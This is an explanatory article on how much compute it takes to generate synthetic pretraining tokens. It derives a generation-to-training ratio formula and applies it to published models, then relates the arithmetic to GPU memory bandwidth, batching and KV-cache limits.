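# The compute cost of generating synthetic pretraining tokens

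## What synthetic pretraining tokens are and why their cost matters

Synthetic pretraining tokens are units of text that one language model writes or rewrites for use in pretraining another. Until about 2024, developers pretrained their models mostly on text written by people, the bulk of it from the web. Since then, several teams have each generated trillions of tokens for a single training corpus. Generating this text takes computation in addition to what training on it requires. Developers who run short of human text can make up the difference with synthetic text if generating it takes little computation, but if it takes a lot, they run short of chips instead.

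### Pretraining and the cost of one token

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that usually run into the billions. Pretraining is the first long stage of setting them. The model starts with random values, reads a very large body of text and predicts what comes next at every point. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The text is split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi describes six open models, pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the compute.

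Engineers count that compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a 2026 lecture by NVIDIA researcher Tramel, gives two rules of thumb: training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes about 2.

The 2 comes from the forward pass, the computation that turns input into a prediction. Nearly all the parameters are weights in large matrices. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum, so each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works from the prediction error back through the layers and does two calculations at each. One finds how the error would change with each weight, which determines the correction to that weight. The other finds how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which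 is used to compute the corrections for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter and the whole training step takes 6. Generating text doesn't change the parameters, so it needs no backward pass.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. The two rules count only these active parameters. With N_t for the active parameters of the model in training and N_g for those of the generator, the model that writes the text, they become:

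- training compute ≈ 6 × N_t × tokens read
- generation compute ≈ 2 × N_g × tokens written

In Tramel's example, a 12-billion-parameter generator uses about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a 6.3-trillion-token dataset that includes them uses about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, so generation adds about 15%. This understates the compute needed for generation because it leaves out reading the source text, generating output that developers discard, and any checking of the rest. The percentage also depends on the relative sizes of the two models. Writing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it once if the models are the same size, and the same amount if the generator is three times as large as the trained model.

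### How much text a model needs

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, because training compute depends on the product of model size and the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best split was about 20 tokens per parameter, in work known as Chinchilla after their model. At this ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes around 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training at this ratio is compute-optimal, meaning that no other division of the same budget gives a better model. Because the ratio is fixed, a budget 100 times larger calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text.

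The rule holds for small models too. *It's All Training* (2026), a report on models that learn from synthetic text alone, gives the optimum for a 600-million-parameter model as about 12 billion tokens. Its developers deliberately used far more, as almost everyone does. NVIDIA pretrained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, or over 360 for each of its 55 billion active parameters. The Chinchilla ratio would give 1.1 trillion tokens in total. This comparison is loose because Hoffmann and colleagues studied models that use every parameter for every token. Counting all 550 billion parameters, the ratio is 36 tokens per parameter. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, nearly 6,000 per parameter.

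A company trains a model once and then runs it for its users billions of times, so it gains from spending more on training if the result is a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tramel calls the resulting pressure for more text structural. The 20-to-1 rule therefore understates the demand, in some cases by a factor of several hundred.

A training run is data-bound when it has less fresh text than its compute could usefully process. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) deliberately created this shortage by limiting a 400-million-parameter model, whose optimum was 8 billion tokens, to 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 billion tokens of human text. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) faced the shortage in practice in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, because they wanted a model that was strong in both languages and good German text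 is far scarcer than good English text. In the main phase of training, they repeated the best tenth of one German web collection 8.4 times, then filled out the German share with machine translations and synthetic text.

More text is available in English, but less than the size of the web suggests. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that two widely used English datasets exclude around 90% of the web text they start from, and that about 80% of what they keep is near-duplicates. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that developers would run out of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032 (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, Associated Press).

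### The kinds of synthetic text

Developers sort synthetic text by how much of it comes from an existing source. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) distinguishes semi-synthetic data, such as augmented web pages and generated solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, where a model produces both the task and the solution. The difference affects compute cost because generating text is easier when the source provides the facts than when the model must supply them.

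Rephrased web pages make up the largest share of synthetic pretraining tokens so far. The generating model receives a document and a prompt and returns the same content in another form. According to the source text in Tramel's example, California generated about 285 TWh of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it solar. In the rephrased version, which keeps the facts but changes almost every word, the state's grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours that year, with solar power supplying close to 20%.

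Su and colleagues did this at scale with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They split each document into segments because the model tended to drop detail from longer passages. They had the model rewrite noisy pages in the style of Wikipedia, and ran good pages through five prompts, including one for a condensed version and one for an organised list of facts. They then removed stock openings ("Here is a paraphrased version:") and discarded outputs under 50 tokens. They obtained about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens from 451 billion tokens of good web text, or more than three per source token.

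**Question-answer pairs** also start from a source, but turn it into a short test with answers. In one example from Su and colleagues, based on a page about dental care, the question is whether flossing still matters for someone who brushes twice a day, and the answer is yes, because floss reaches places that a brush cannot. They appended such pairs to the source passage so that the model trains on the facts first and on questions that use them straight after. Generating the pairs doesn't always require a model. The K2 Team used no GPU time to add questions to web pages, because an ordinary program could answer them. One such question was how often the letter g occurs in the text.

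**Textbook-style text** takes most of its content from the generator's own parameters rather than from a source document, although the generator may receive a web extract as a starting point. For example, a prompt might ask for a chapter on photosynthesis for twelve-year-olds. The generator then explains step by step how plants use light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and adds an exercise at the end. The difficulty is deciding what to ask for. Tramel argues that textbook-style generation doesn't scale to trillions of tokens because the list of things a model should know is endless, whereas anyone rephrasing can work through the documents on the web.

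**Reasoning traces** are worked solutions that show the intermediate steps. For example, a generator asked whether 221 is prime might rule out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as factors, find that 13 times 17 is 221, and answer no. For *K2-Horizon*, the team had two models solve a pool of about 250 million mathematical problems, then combined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one document. Traces are long. The median solution to the team's programming tasks was 8,600 tokens, and 11% of attempts reached the limit of 32,000. Problems about primes and prime factors made up 4% of the mathematical pool, but 59% of one generator's overlong attempts and 70% of the other's.

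Different kinds of synthetic data can also be combined. The K2 Team used a second model to rewrite finished traces as debates, interviews and conversations between students, which produced 1.5 trillion tokens. Each of those documents passed through two models, so a full estimate has to include the compute used by both.

A reasoning trace used in pretraining looks much like the output of a model in reinforcement learning, a later stage of development, but it is used differently. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters in favour of the successful ones. In pretraining, the model instead learns to predict the next token of an existing text, which may even contain errors. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic data unverified because it considered that a solution with a wrong answer still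 contains thousands of useful tokens. Reinforcement learning also requires compute to keep generating new attempts, because they come from the model as it currently stands. A synthetic corpus can be stored and reused for many models, as the K2 corpus was for four.

### From billions to trillions of tokens

Cosmopedia, released by Hugging Face in 2024, was an early public attempt to generate synthetic text in large volume. Hugging Face reports that it contains 25 billion tokens in 30 million files of textbooks, blog posts and stories, all generated by the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. This is a small amount for pretraining, barely enough for a compute-optimal model of just over a billion parameters.

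Rephrasing led to much larger synthetic datasets. Before the end of the same year, Su and colleagues released Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. Of these, 1.9 trillion were synthetic, 76 times as many as in Cosmopedia. In 2025 the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models, which is a smaller total, but reasoning takes more compute per token to generate. Hugging Face reports that Z.ai used these tokens in mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main training run and uses more selective text.

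The totals for 2026 are larger again. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, which prepared the data for it and two smaller models, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The largest disclosed total for a 2026 model appears to be that of *K2-Horizon*, whose corpus of 22 trillion tokens includes about 10 trillion synthetic ones, 400 times as many as Cosmopedia had less than three years earlier. The 375-billion-parameter flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, of which about 7 trillion were synthetic if the share was the same as in the full corpus.

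Not every model uses such proportions. *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026) gives a synthetic share of 13% for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from the company poolside.

### The dispute over efficiency

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doubted early on that this growth made sense. At a United Nations event in May 2024, he said OpenAI had experimented with generating a lot of synthetic data. According to O'Brien, he added that it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in, saying that "somehow that seems inefficient."

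A quadrillion tokens is a hundred times the K2-Horizon total. By the two rules of thumb, a 3-billion-parameter generator would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write that much, slightly less than the main pretraining run of Nemotron 3 Ultra used. Training a model with 55 billion active parameters on the result would take 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than fifty times as much. So with a small generator, most of the compute in Altman's example would go to training. If the generator also had 55 billion active parameters, writing the text would take a third as much compute as training on it, not counting discarded drafts and checking.

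Tramel argues, on the other side, that generating a token will at some point become cheaper than finding one, because fresh human text is getting scarcer and the price of running a model is falling, by his estimate about tenfold with each generation of chips. He also warns that text in a single format soon stops helping, however much of it there is. Model collapse, the decline that occurs when models train repeatedly on only their own output, is a more extreme form of the same problem. Developers pay both to generate a token and to train on it, so they waste money twice if the model learns nothing from it.

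Hugging Face already sees developers moving compute from training to data preparation. The generation-to-training ratio, R, measures this shift. It is the compute spent generating, filtering and verifying the synthetic text, divided by the compute spent training on the whole dataset. In Tramel's worked example, R is about 0.15. The open questions are how high R is when every part of the work is counted, and at what level a developer would do better to spend the same compute on something else, such as a larger model or another pass over the human text.

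## Counting the arithmetic of generating a token

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter counts only the compute used to generate a token. Prompts, discarded reasoning and rejected documents add to the compute behind each token that reaches the training set. But a developer can train a model on the same synthetic text more than once, or train several models on it, which spreads the generation compute over more training. The generation-to-training ratio R can be written as a short formula with a term for each of these factors.

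### Reading, writing and throwing away

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the generator processes the whole prompt at once (the instructions and, for rephrasing, the source document). In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and each new token becomes the input for the next step. The generator stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so it doesn't reprocess earlier text at each step. Every token therefore passes through the weights once and takes about 2 × N_g FLOP, whether the generator reads it or writes it. Chips process a prompt much faster than they write an output of the same length, but the arithmetic is about the same.

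Let p be the number of prompt tokens the generator reads for each token it writes. Each output token then takes 2 × N_g × (1 + p) FLOP. When a model rewrites a page at about its original length, p is close to 1, so reading doubles the compute. Other tasks have much higher values of p. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports token counts for two post-training datasets. For the helpfulness dataset, the generator read 273 million tokens and wrote 24 million, so p was 11.6 and output made up only 8% of the tokens processed. For the summarisation dataset, it read 166 million and wrote 54 million, so p was 3.1.

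The rephrasing for Nemotron-CC had a lower p. If the generator read all 451 billion tokens of good web text once for each of the five prompts, it read nearly 2.3 trillion tokens to write 1.5 trillion, so p was about 1.5. A single prompt asking for all five versions would have cut p to 0.3, provided the generator could follow it without writing worse text.

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and a developer who wants only the answer discards the reasoning. With h discarded reasoning tokens per output token, the compute rises to 2 × N_g × (1 + p + h). A generator that writes 4,000 tokens of planning before a 1,000-token textbook passage has h = 4. If the developer trains on the reasoning as well, as the K2 Team did with its mathematical solutions, h is zero because those tokens are part of the output.

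Filters then remove some of the output. If a fraction a of the generated tokens survives, the developer has to generate 1/a tokens for each one that enters the training set. The compute behind each of those tokens is:

2 × N_g × (1 + p + h) / a

A 3-billion-parameter generator uses 6 billion FLOP to generate a token. If it also processes one prompt token per output token, and the developer keeps half of the output, it uses 24 billion FLOP per token kept. If h is also 4, this rises to 72 billion.

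Developers need to measure a in tokens rather than documents, because failed attempts can be much longer than successful ones. Suppose a tenth of the attempts at a set of problems hit a 32,000-token limit and the rest average 8,600 tokens, roughly as the K2 Team saw on its programming tasks. Dropping the attempts that hit the limit then loses 10% of the documents but 29% of the tokens.

Developers can lose more text when they assemble the final corpus. Marin, an open project for training language models, combined 152 public datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens, then removed 2.13 trillion, or about 8%, as duplicates (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Synthetic text removed at this stage lowers *a* just as much as text that fails a quality filter.

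### Why only active parameters count

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused for any given token. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, most of them in blocks of weights called experts. In each layer that has experts, the model picks 8 of 384 for each token and also uses 2 that process every token. Each token's calculation uses about 23 billion parameters. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that this design lets the total number of parameters grow without a proportional increase in computation.

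The Marin team first planned a model with 360 billion total parameters, then found a way to fit 535 billion on its chips. Both versions have about 23 billion active parameters, so they take about the same compute per token. Counting all 535 billion would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of about 23.

A very large mixture-of-experts generator can write text with as little arithmetic as a much smaller model that uses all its parameters. The inactive weights still take up memory, which affects how many chips the job needs and how fast it runs, but they don't add to the FLOP count.

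### The extra cost of long contexts

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* treats the compute needed per token as proportional to model size only when the context (all the text the model is taking into account) is short.

In each layer, attention compares a vector for the current token with a stored vector for every earlier token. It then adds up another set of stored vectors, counting more heavily those whose tokens matched best. Each step takes one multiplication and one addition per vector entry, so if the vectors have d entries, attention takes about 4 × d FLOP per layer for each earlier token. This arithmetic grows with the distance from the start of the text, while the arithmetic for the model's weights is the same at every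 position.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model with 48 layers and a width of 6,144. In 36 of the layers, each token attends only to the most recent 2,048 tokens, while the other 12 cover the whole context. The weights take 46 billion FLOP per token. By this calculation, attention adds about 7% to that at the end of a 4,096-token context, 14% at 16,384 and 46% at 65,536, the three context lengths that Marin's developers used in turn to train the model. If all 48 layers covered the whole context, attention would add 168% at 65,536 tokens.

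Most rephrasing uses short prompts and outputs. With about a thousand tokens in each, attention would add at most 5% to the weight arithmetic in a generator built like Marin's model. Over a reasoning trace of 32,000 tokens, it would add an average of 14%. The percentages are higher for small generators, because halving a layer's width cuts its weights to about a quarter but its attention arithmetic only to a half.

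Attention adds to training compute too, so it changes R by less than these figures suggest. If the generator and the trained model have similar designs and process texts of similar length, attention raises generation and training compute by about the same percentage. The correction matters when the generator's contexts are much longer than the trained model's, as when it reads a whole book to write a one-page summary.

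### From one token to the ratio

Let D be the number of tokens that a model reads in training, including repeats, and s the share of them that is synthetic. Training takes 6 × N_t × D FLOP. The model reads s × D synthetic tokens, but if it makes e passes over them, the developer has to generate only s × D / e. If m models of the same size all train on this text in the same way, each one's share of the generation compute is 1/m. So for each model:

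generation compute = (s × D) / (e × m) × 2 × N_g × (1 + p + h) / a

Dividing by the training compute cancels D and turns 2/6 into 1/3:

**R = s × (N_g / N_t) × (1 + p + h) / (3 × a × e × m)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | synthetic share of the tokens read in training |
| N_g, N_t | active parameters of the generator and the trained model |
| p | prompt tokens read per output token |
| h | reasoning tokens written and discarded per output token |
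| a | fraction of generated tokens kept |
| e | passes over the synthetic text |
| m | models trained on it |

In the simplest case, a generator writes all the training text for a new model of its own size. The generator uses no prompt, the developer keeps all the output, and one model trains on it once. Then s, a, e and m are all 1, p and h are 0, and R is 1/3. This matches Epoch AI's figure that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading or writing one with a finished model.

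The formula also gives the 15% in Tramel's example, where s is 0.30 and the generator is 1.5 times as large as the trained model. If we also count the compute used to read the sources, with p = 1.5 as estimated for Nemotron-CC, R rises to 0.38.

Because D cancels, R doesn't depend on how much text the model is trained on. If a developer doubles the length of a training run and keeps the same synthetic share, they have to generate twice as much text, but training compute also doubles, so R stays the same.

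The formula covers only generation. Scoring and verifying the text take additional compute, as does training a generator if the developer needs a custom one.

### How published formulas differ

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, use a formula with the same structure and fewer terms. They count 4 FLOP per generator parameter for each rewritten token, half for reading the source and half for writing the new version. This amounts to setting p to 1 and h to 0, with no losses, one pass and one trained model. R is then 2/3 × s × N_g / N_t. (In their paper, the letter R stands for the share of rewritten text, which is s here.)

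Their experiments are at opposite ends of the range. In one, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture with 32% rewritten text from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and generation took under 2% as much compute as training. In another set, each generator was the same size as the model trained on its output, so a run on rewritten text alone has an R of 2/3. The compute needed to train on 24 passes over 5 billion tokens of human text (120 billion tokens in total) is then enough to generate and train on only 72 billion rewritten tokens.

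Roberts and colleagues don't count the compute used to train the generator. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter generator took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times the budget of the 22-billion-parameter run. Leaving this out makes sense for a public model, since its developer has already used that compute and further use of the model doesn't add to it. The result would be very different for someone who had to train the generator for a single project.

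Finding the source documents is another cost. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, include it because they studied the last phase of pretraining, when developers often add text from a particular field. To find medical pages for rephrasing, they ran a small classifier over a general web collection, and it had to score about 22 tokens for each one they selected. Their total cost has three parts:

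- training: 6 × N_t × tokens read
- finding sources: source tokens × the cost of finding one
- generation: 2 × N_g × synthetic tokens written

Finding a source token takes 22 times the compute the classifier uses per token, plus a share of the one-time compute for training the classifier. How much this adds to each synthetic token depends on how many synthetic tokens the generator writes per source token, which Ostapenko and colleagues call the expansion factor.

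In the medical experiment, a 3-billion-parameter generator turned 2.25 billion source tokens into 2.78 billion new ones, an expansion factor of about 1.2. The classifier was a version of BERT, which usually has about 110 million parameters. At that size, scoring 22 tokens for each one selected takes 4.8 billion FLOP, or 3.9 billion per synthetic token. Writing the token takes 6 billion, so the search, which most estimates ignore, adds about 65%. The share is this large because the generator is small and the threshold is strict. With a 30-billion-parameter generator, the same search would add less than 7%. A looser threshold would also reduce the compute. At a score of 2.5 out of 5, 28% of the web collection counted as medical, so the classifier would score about 4 tokens for each one selected.

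Ostapenko and colleagues leave out the compute for reading prompts. Their generator had to read every source token at least once, which takes another 4.9 billion FLOP per synthetic token, more than the search they included. A full estimate for rephrasing in a narrow field needs to include both the search and the reading.

### A public example

Marin's 2026 run is a useful larger example because the team has published all the necessary figures. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes the plan to train the model, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. Dial reports that the team finished on November 5, 2026. Training compute was 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Held gives a range of 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent models with public weights, so 18 trillion is fairly ordinary.

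Marin's corpus comes from existing datasets, with most of the text derived from public crawls. Suppose instead that a developer generated all 18 trillion tokens for this one run and that the model read each token once. The table gives R, calculated from the formula, for three sizes of generator.

| Active parameters of the generator | No prompt, nothing discarded | p = 1, a = 0.5 | p = 1, a = 0.5, h = 4 |
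|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 23 billion (same as Marin) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.0 |
| 30 billion | 0.43 | 1.74 | 5.2 |

With no prompt and nothing discarded, the 3-billion-parameter generator uses 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This is slightly less than Marin used to pretrain an earlier model with 2 billion active parameters, but it adds only 4% to the compute for the large run. The 30-billion-parameter generator needs ten times as much.

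The middle column is closer to ordinary rephrasing with strict filtering. Reading a source as long as the output doubles the compute, and discarding half the output doubles it again, so every figure is four times that in the first column. In the last column, the generator also writes four tokens of discarded reasoning for each output token. It processes six tokens per output token instead of two, which makes R twelve times that in the first column. The 30-billion-parameter generator then uses 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to repeat the whole Marin training run five times.

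Generation takes as much compute as training when R is 1. Under the assumptions of the middle column, this happens when the generator has about 17 billion active parameters, or just under 6 billion with the discarded reasoning included.

All these figures assume that s is 1, which is higher than most developers would choose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested synthetic shares from 10% to 90% and found the best results between 60% and 80%, though its default was an even split. An even split would halve every number in the table. The 30-billion-parameter generator would then have an R of 0.87 in the middle column, so generation would still take nearly as much compute as training.

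### Which terms move the ratio most

Generator size has the widest range, from about a billion active parameters to more than a hundred billion, and R changes in direct proportion. Ostapenko and colleagues' estimates for two mathematical datasets illustrate the difference. For TinyGSM, a set of 1.8 billion tokens written by GPT-3.5, they assumed a generator of 175 billion parameters and estimated 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model later rewrote that set into 6.5 billion tokens. At 14 billion FLOP per token, this took 9.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a seventh of the compute for 3.6 times as much text. The smaller model started from the larger one's work, so the full compute for the new dataset includes both steps. How small a generator can be before the text gets worse has to be determined by experiment.

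Prompts and discarded reasoning can matter almost as much. With a p of 11.6, as in the helpfulness data, generation takes nearly 13 times as much compute as writing alone. But p and h add to each other, whereas the other terms multiply, so it helps most to reduce the larger of the two first. With an h of 4 and a p of 1, removing the prompt saves only a sixth of the compute, while turning off the reasoning saves two thirds.

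Lowering the kept fraction raises R much more when the fraction is already low. A drop from 100% to 90% raises R by 11%, while a drop from 20% to 10% doubles it.

Extra passes over the synthetic text and extra models trained on it both reduce generation's share of the compute. A second pass halves R, although the model may learn less from the repeated text. *It's All Training* divides the compute for its final corpus among four models and notes that the generation share will shrink with each additional one. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest treating a dataset for many models as a separate budget, leaving training compute out of the calculation. The reduction from extra models depends on their size, so when sizes differ, the calculation should use the combined training compute of all the models that use the text, rather than setting m to the number of models.

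The K2-Horizon models show how uneven this can be. Training the largest, with 23 billion active parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 3.7-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens took about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Sharing a corpus between the two is like having an m of 1.2 for the large model and more than 5 for the small one.

R also falls as the trained model grows if the generator stays the same size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute calls for only ten times as much text, so generation compute rises tenfold and R drops to a tenth. Roberts and colleagues cite this as one reason the best share of rewritten text increases with the budget in their experiments. R stops falling if developers enlarge the generator in proportion to the trained model.

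*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports measurements that show the same trend. Producing the data took 26.7% of the total GPU-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, or 0.36 and 0.24 times the GPU-hours used for pretraining. If this ratio had fallen in inverse proportion to model size, it would have been 0.13 for the larger model. Because the measurements are in GPU-hours and include training the generator, they don't test the formula directly.

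The least favourable case is a small model that needs a lot of text. If a 30-billion-parameter generator wrote all 22 trillion tokens for the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, R would be 2.7 even with no prompt and no output discarded. If the largest K2-Horizon model also trained on 15.1 trillion of those tokens, R for the two models together would be about 0.5.

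## From arithmetic to GPU-hours and money

The ratio R compares amounts of arithmetic, but developers pay for time on GPUs, the processors that train and run most language models. Two jobs with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 14 times as many active parameters as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (70 billion against 5 billion), but it took only about twice as many GPU-hours per token when NVIDIA benchmarked open models on its H100 chip. A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and in text generation the fetching often takes longer than the calculation.

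### Why decode leaves a GPU idle

In prefill, the GPU reads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt. In decode, it reads all the active weights again at every step, so generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand reads of those weights.

NVIDIA (2026) lists a server with eight of its current B200 GPUs at 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Each GPU can therefore do 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and read 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 560 FLOP for every byte. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs 2 FLOP per token, so a B200 writing a single document does only 2 FLOP for each byte it reads and uses less than 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity.

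For Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so the GPU can generate at most 114 tokens per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on the older A100 chip, and gets 14 tokens per second with the GPU idle 99.4% of the time.

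The remedy is batching, or writing many documents at once. The GPU reads a weight and uses it for the next token of every document in the batch, so a batch of 100 does 200 FLOP per byte. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

batch size = (bytes per weight × FLOP per second) / (2 × bytes read per second)

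For the B200, this threshold is 281 documents. Below it, a step takes 8.75 milliseconds regardless of batch size, so adding a document takes almost no extra time. Above it, the step time grows in proportion to the batch and the cost per token stops falling. At 281 documents, the 70-billion-parameter model can generate at most about 32,000 tokens per second, compared with 114 for one document.

Model size cancels out of the formula, so the threshold depends only on the chip and the number format. Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, calculates 295 for one setup. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications for its next-generation Rubin chips imply about 400. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, puts it at around 300 in a 2026 lecture hosted by Patel. He adds that operators usually double or triple the figure because real hardware doesn't reach its specifications.

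Prefill can reach the threshold without batching if the prompt is long enough, since a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight 1,000 times each time it is read from memory. Training also reaches it, because each step processes many thousands of tokens. Decode, the phase that produces the synthetic text, needs batching to reach it.

Measured throughput rises sharply with batching. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of running small audio-language models on an H100. One model generated 53 tokens per second when it processed requests one at a time, and 5,695 with batching and better software, while its utilisation rose from 0.1% to 10%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model generated tokens faster than any other in the test but reached only 3.3% utilisation, because such a small model does little arithmetic per byte.

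### What limits the batch

A generator stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, in GPU memory, and each document in the batch needs its own cache. Llama 3.3 70B stores about 164,000 numbers per token. At one byte per number, the cache for a 1,000-token source and a 1,000-token rewrite takes 0.33 gigabytes. The weights fill 70 of a B200's 180 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 335 documents. If each document has 8,000 tokens, only 84 fit, and at 32,000 tokens, the length limit for some of the K2 Team's reasoning traces, 21 fit.

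The GPU also has to read these caches at every step. Schreiber, of the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that the GPU reads the weights once per step for the whole batch but has to read a separate cache for each document. Halfway through a 1,000-token rewrite, reading one document's cache takes 31 microseconds on a B200, about as long as the arithmetic for its next token. With 335 documents in the batch, each step needs about 19 milliseconds for memory reads and 10 for arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are still idle nearly half the time.

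Long outputs therefore take more GPU time than one would estimate from their FLOP count. On a B200, NVIDIA measured 25,870 output tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b with prompts and outputs of 1,024 tokens each. When outputs were lengthened to 32,768 tokens, the rate fell to 6,279. GPU time per output token quadrupled, even though weight arithmetic per output token nearly halved because each prompt was spread over 32 times as many output tokens. For long prompts, GPU time rises roughly in line with the FLOP count. When NVIDIA lengthened the prompt to 8,192 tokens and kept the output at 1,024, weight arithmetic per output token rose 4.5 times and GPU time 4.2 times.

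Splitting a model across more GPUs can lower the cost of generation by making room for larger batches. Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook* benchmarked 18 open models on H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. On one H100, the weights of gpt-oss-120b left room for about 45,000 cached tokens, or roughly five documents of the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. Splitting the model across two GPUs made room for about 810,000 tokens, or 99 such documents. Throughput per GPU rose from 3,138 to 6,117 tokens per second, which nearly halved the cost of the job.

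Another option is to move the caches to the server's ordinary memory. *BatchGen* (2026) tests this with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights occupy 642 of the 768 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight H20s. Other software could process only 8 to 16 documents at a time. Moving the caches allowed more than 1,800, but the job finished only 1.31 to 1.85 times as fast because the caches had to be transferred over a much slower connection.

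Mixture-of-experts generators need larger batches because different documents use different experts. In a layer that picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, as in Marin's model, one token uses 2% of them. Erdil's formula, which assumes experts are chosen at random, implies that a batch of 48 documents uses about 64% of the experts and a batch of 200 uses nearly all of them. With 200 documents, the GPU reads almost every expert's weights, but each expert processes only about four tokens on average. Pope therefore multiplies the threshold by the ratio of total to active parameters. This ratio is about 23 for Marin's model, which raises the threshold from 281 to about 6,500 documents.

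Few setups have enough memory for that many ordinary caches, so some developers have redesigned attention to shrink the caches. DeepSeek's models store one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token in each layer, instead of separate vectors for every part of the attention calculation. Erdil notes that this quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that the extra arithmetic is worthwhile for mixture-of-experts models, because smaller caches allow the large batches they need.

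### What offline generation gains

A company that serves users has to answer quickly, which limits its batch sizes. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* measures how GPU throughput changes with the speed each user gets, using about eight input tokens for each output token. When every user received 200 tokens per second, each GPU processed 2,558 tokens per second, counting input and output. At 50 per user the rate was 8,973, and the highest rate in any configuration was 10,284. A developer generating synthetic documents has no users waiting, so it can run at the highest rate and get four times as much text from each GPU as a service that gives each user 200 tokens per second.

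Waiting even longer saves little more. Once the batch is large enough to spread out the time spent reading the weights, each document still needs its own arithmetic and cache. Pope therefore expects that a slow mode for users willing to wait several minutes wouldn't be much cheaper than an ordinary service.

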